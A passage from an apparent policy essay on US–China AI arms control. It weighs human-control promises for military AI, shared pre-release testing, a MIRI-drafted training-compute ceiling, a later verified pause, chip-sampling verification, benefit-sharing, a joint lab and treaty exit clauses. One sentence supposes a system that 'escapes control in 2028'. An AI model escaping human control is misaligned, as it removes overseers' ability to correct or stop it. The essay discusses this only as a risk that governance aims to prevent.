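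The nuclear promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima required no change in American policy, because the 2022 US nuclear policy review had already committed the country to keeping a human in the loop. Britain made a similar commitment that year in a joint paper with the United States and France. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it, and China did so in Lima six months later.

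The Shenzhen understanding would go much further, but Bessent described it in two ways. AsiaOne reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, and these would break the first rule but probably not the second.

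Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is broad enough to include what Bessent described, and Beijing may have seen no need to be more specific. But Beijing can later deny making a promise that China's own account leaves out. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

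Neither country could reliably detect a breach. Satellite photographs of a missile launch don't show whether a person or a program chose the target. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is also "involved" in some sense. Good evidence would probably come from a defector or captured equipment, perhaps after a war had started.

The nuclear promise is likely to hold anyway, because few leaders want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The incentives for restraint are weaker with drones and air defence. If one side's weapons need human approval to fire and the other's do not, the slower side may lose, so each side has a reason to reduce human control and no way to check whether the other has done the same.

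### Testing, where one side can already look

No American–Chinese text covers testing before release. The new dialogue is the obvious place to discuss it, and Bessent expects the two countries to share testing practices. Progress may stop there. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

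China would learn more from mutual testing than the United States would. American and British testers can already download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it without needing permission, as they did with Kimi K3. Chinese testers can use the leading American models only as customers, after release and with the safeguards on, and the American labs restrict even that access. Washington therefore has little reason to offer mutual testing unless Beijing starts keeping its best models closed, as Chinese officials have been considering.

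Shared testing would also require the two countries to agree first on the tests, which are sensitive. For example, a good test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent contains correct instructions for making one. So each country might prefer to run its own secret tests and exchange only the results.

The other country would then need to know that the lab had released the same model it tested. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, can help. Changing even one number in the model's weights produces a different string. The testers record the hash, and an inspector later computes it again from the copy running in the data centre. If the two strings match, the weights are the same. The string does not reveal the weights, but the inspector has to trust the machine that computes it.

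The public would quickly notice if a lab released a model without testing it. But a lab that used an untested model only for its own research could keep that secret for months.

Britain would contribute expertise in return for a role. The UN would offer a wider forum, but the United States, the main host of AI labs, does not want one. In February it was one of only two countries to vote against the membership of a UN scientific panel on AI. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within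 a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to pursue the idea.

### A ceiling on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has written the most complete draft of a limit on AI training. In it, Scher and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that any other country could join.

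The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ if they declared them and accepted monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the ceiling. New models would therefore have to be much smaller than those of several years ago, though people could keep using existing ones. A training run the size of AlphaFold's would fall in the middle band, so a biology lab could do one if it met the declaration and monitoring requirements.

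To enforce the ceiling, countries would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a registered site open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so anyone below the chip threshold would find it hard to break the ban, although they could reach 10²² operations in 18 days. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a registered site.

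The accounts would have to be very accurate. If they missed one per cent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 171,000, and a cluster of that size could pass the ceiling in about four hours. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is almost four times 171,000.

The most intrusive part of the draft is a ban on research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban covers the first kind of research because better algorithms let labs build more capable models without exceeding a limit on operations. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic progress was halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Five years at that rate would bring 7.5 halvings, a factor of about 180, so a lab could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what had taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ at the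 start.

Research is also much harder to monitor than chips. A mathematician needs little more than a laptop to write down a good idea. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and would sometimes struggle to tell forbidden research from ordinary computer science. An American law against publishing algorithms would also face a First Amendment challenge.

The United States would give up the next generation of models and much of the value of its data centres. China would give up its chance to catch up, because the ceiling is far below the best existing models and Chinese labs could not train models to match them. In practice, the draft would freeze the American lead, even though it sets the same ceiling for everyone. The United States could make the draft more acceptable to China by retiring its best models or sharing access to them, but it would be very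 hard to win support for either in Washington.

Britain would lose frontier research jobs in London but would be safer from a danger it can't control alone. Its ministers would need a new law to enforce the ceiling.

The draft also allows protective measures against any state that tries to build superintelligence, signatory or not, on the grounds that one defector could endanger everyone. Smaller countries might object to a rule they had no part in making, and Beijing, which already sees American chip controls as containment, would want to know who decides when there is enough evidence to act.

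### A pause from 2035

The AI Futures Project's Plan A schedules a full pause much later, from 2035 to 2040. Before then, the United States and China would regulate AI jointly, declare their data centres and keep track of their chips. Inspectors would begin the pause with years of records, whereas under the MIRI draft they would have to count everything while the ban was taking effect.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the declared chips. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they hold, and that developers keep a record of each training run. An inspector would check that the fingerprints on the sampled chips match a declared run. The inspector could also repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it produces the recorded result.

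If a cheat uses a share $s$ of the declared chips and inspectors choose $k$ chips at random, the chance that they miss all of the cheat's chips is

$$(1-s)^k$$

China has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A secret run on 100,000 of them would use almost 6 per cent of the total, and inspectors who checked 50 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one used in the run. This assumes that nobody can tamper with the fingerprints or steer inspectors away from particular racks. If the hardware were that secure, checking the declared chips would take fairly little effort.

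Sampling would not find undeclared chips. To find those, inspectors would compare factory records with the inventory and look for signs of a secret project, such as its power use. A state planning to cheat would therefore focus on hiding chips early, perhaps years before the pause.

A five-year pause is also longer than Gan's model allows unless monitoring becomes cheaper or compute stops growing. Plan A's long preparation could help make monitoring cheaper if engineers use the time to build better inspection tools.

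The late date makes Plan A easier to sign than the MIRI draft, because today's leaders would get the credit while their successors bore most of the burden. The delay also makes the promise less believable. The choice between the two depends largely on when dangerous systems will arrive. A pause in 2035 would come too late to stop a system that escapes control in 2028, so Plan A works only if the joint rules before the pause slow development enough. Lifland, who works on the project, wants the United States to pause much sooner.

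### Sharing the benefits, or the lab

An agreement that only forbids things offers little to countries without frontier labs. Benefit-sharing proposals would give them access to models or computing power, or a share of the profits. The best-known precedent is the civilian nuclear help offered under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN General Assembly endorsed the general idea in July 2024, when it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build AI skills.

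Benefit-sharing is unusually easy to verify, because a country notices at once when its access stops. The supplier can also cut off a partner that cheats, at least if it provides access to a model as a service rather than a copy of the weights. Benefit-sharing could matter most for countries with cheap energy and money for data centres, since labs might otherwise move forbidden training runs there.

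China would be harder to satisfy because it has good models of its own, and the American products it might want most have the greatest military value. Washington could more easily offer medicines, scientific tools and safety research. Britain would probably contribute research and testing skills to such a scheme while depending on American models.

Countries could develop advanced AI together in a joint laboratory. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international institution that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI, while everyone else observed a moratorium. Member states would jointly support it and share its benefits. In an American–Chinese version, each country's researchers would see what the other's were building, so neither country would have to guess how far behind it was.

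The United States would give up the most, because its researchers would have to teach Chinese colleagues the methods that keep American labs ahead. China would have to let foreigners take part in its most sensitive work and would lose the independence it has spent years building. Britain could offer a site and researchers from DeepMind, though Google would have to agree to part with its technology.

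Even with a joint lab, inspectors would still have to count chips everywhere else. The lab could also make a breakout more dangerous, because researchers who went home would know everything the lab had discovered, and a government with hidden chips could use that knowledge immediately.

A joint lab is also far from current American policy, because it would have to give Chinese government scientists the weights. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the company's two best models.

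Something similar failed in 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted them to give up the bombs first. China could raise a similar objection to any joint lab that left existing American models under American control.

### How a limit should end

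States also have to agree on when the limits end, the subject of Finke's paper. They could end on a fixed date or, as Finke suggests for a leader with time to spare, once it is judged safe to lift them.

Ending a training limit on a fixed date avoids arguments about safety, but the limit could end before the danger has passed. If it is due to expire on 1 January, each country has a reason to spend the previous year collecting chips and planning its first run. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

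If the limits last until a safety condition is met, somebody has to decide when that has happened. If both countries must agree, either can prolong the limits. The United States might want to do so while its lead is frozen, and China might if its chip industry were catching up. Independent scientists could decide instead, but neither government is likely to let outsiders determine when it may restart a programme it considers vital to its security. A ceiling that rises in small steps might be easier to accept, because a mistake at one step would become apparent before the next.

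Governments will also want a way to leave an agreement in an emergency, such as Finke's case of an outsider that suddenly acquires chips. But if leaving is easy, countries can also do it without a real emergency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed it had only that one day left to wait. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

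In an AI agreement, inspectors should stay throughout the notice period so that the other parties can see what the departing state is preparing and prepare themselves. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats after two years of a pause needs less than six months to overtake the leader. Three months' notice under inspection would usefully add to that time. Requiring a full new notice period after every suspended notice would close North Korea's loophole.

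### Does the record fit the incentives?

| Level of restraint | United States | China | United Kingdom | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Agreed with China in September 2026 | Agreed with the United States | Outside the channel | Traces on victims' networks, if the incident leaves the lab |
| Limits on use | Nuclear promise; wider military promise, according to Bessent | Nuclear promise; wider promise missing from its readout | Nuclear promise | A defector or captured equipment |
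| Testing before release | No text with China; already tests Chinese open models | No text with the United States; would gain most from mutual access | Voluntary access through AISI | An untested public release; internal use could stay hidden |
| Limits on training | Would give up its next models | Would give up catching up and have to declare smuggled chips | Would lose some research jobs | Missing chips, random checks, whistleblowers |
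| A verified pause | Would stop while ahead | Would stop while behind and admit inspectors | Would give up least | The same signs, with less time to act on them |

The record so far fits the incentives well. The United States and China agreed to the steps that required the smallest concessions and avoided any that would slow a lab. They also kept competing over chips. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to test the détente.

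That is weak evidence for any particular theory, because almost every account of the two governments predicts that they would do the easy things first. Two leaders who wanted a friendly summit and had no interest in AI safety might have announced the same channel. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen suggests that the two sides may start with something easy to build trust, but he was referring to farm trade and counted AI among the contentious subjects.

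The Paris Call fits less well. Its promises require about as little as the September ones, yet neither the United States nor China signed, so the burden of the commitments can't explain their decision. Trump dislikes international schemes to govern AI, and both governments may prefer to deal with each other directly, without giving smaller countries a say over the terms. Burnham's G20 plan faces the same obstacle, however modest he makes it.

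Countries sometimes agree to easy steps before more demanding ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. But the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments the previous autumn, and the test ban followed years of negotiation. No comparable talks on AI training limits are under way.
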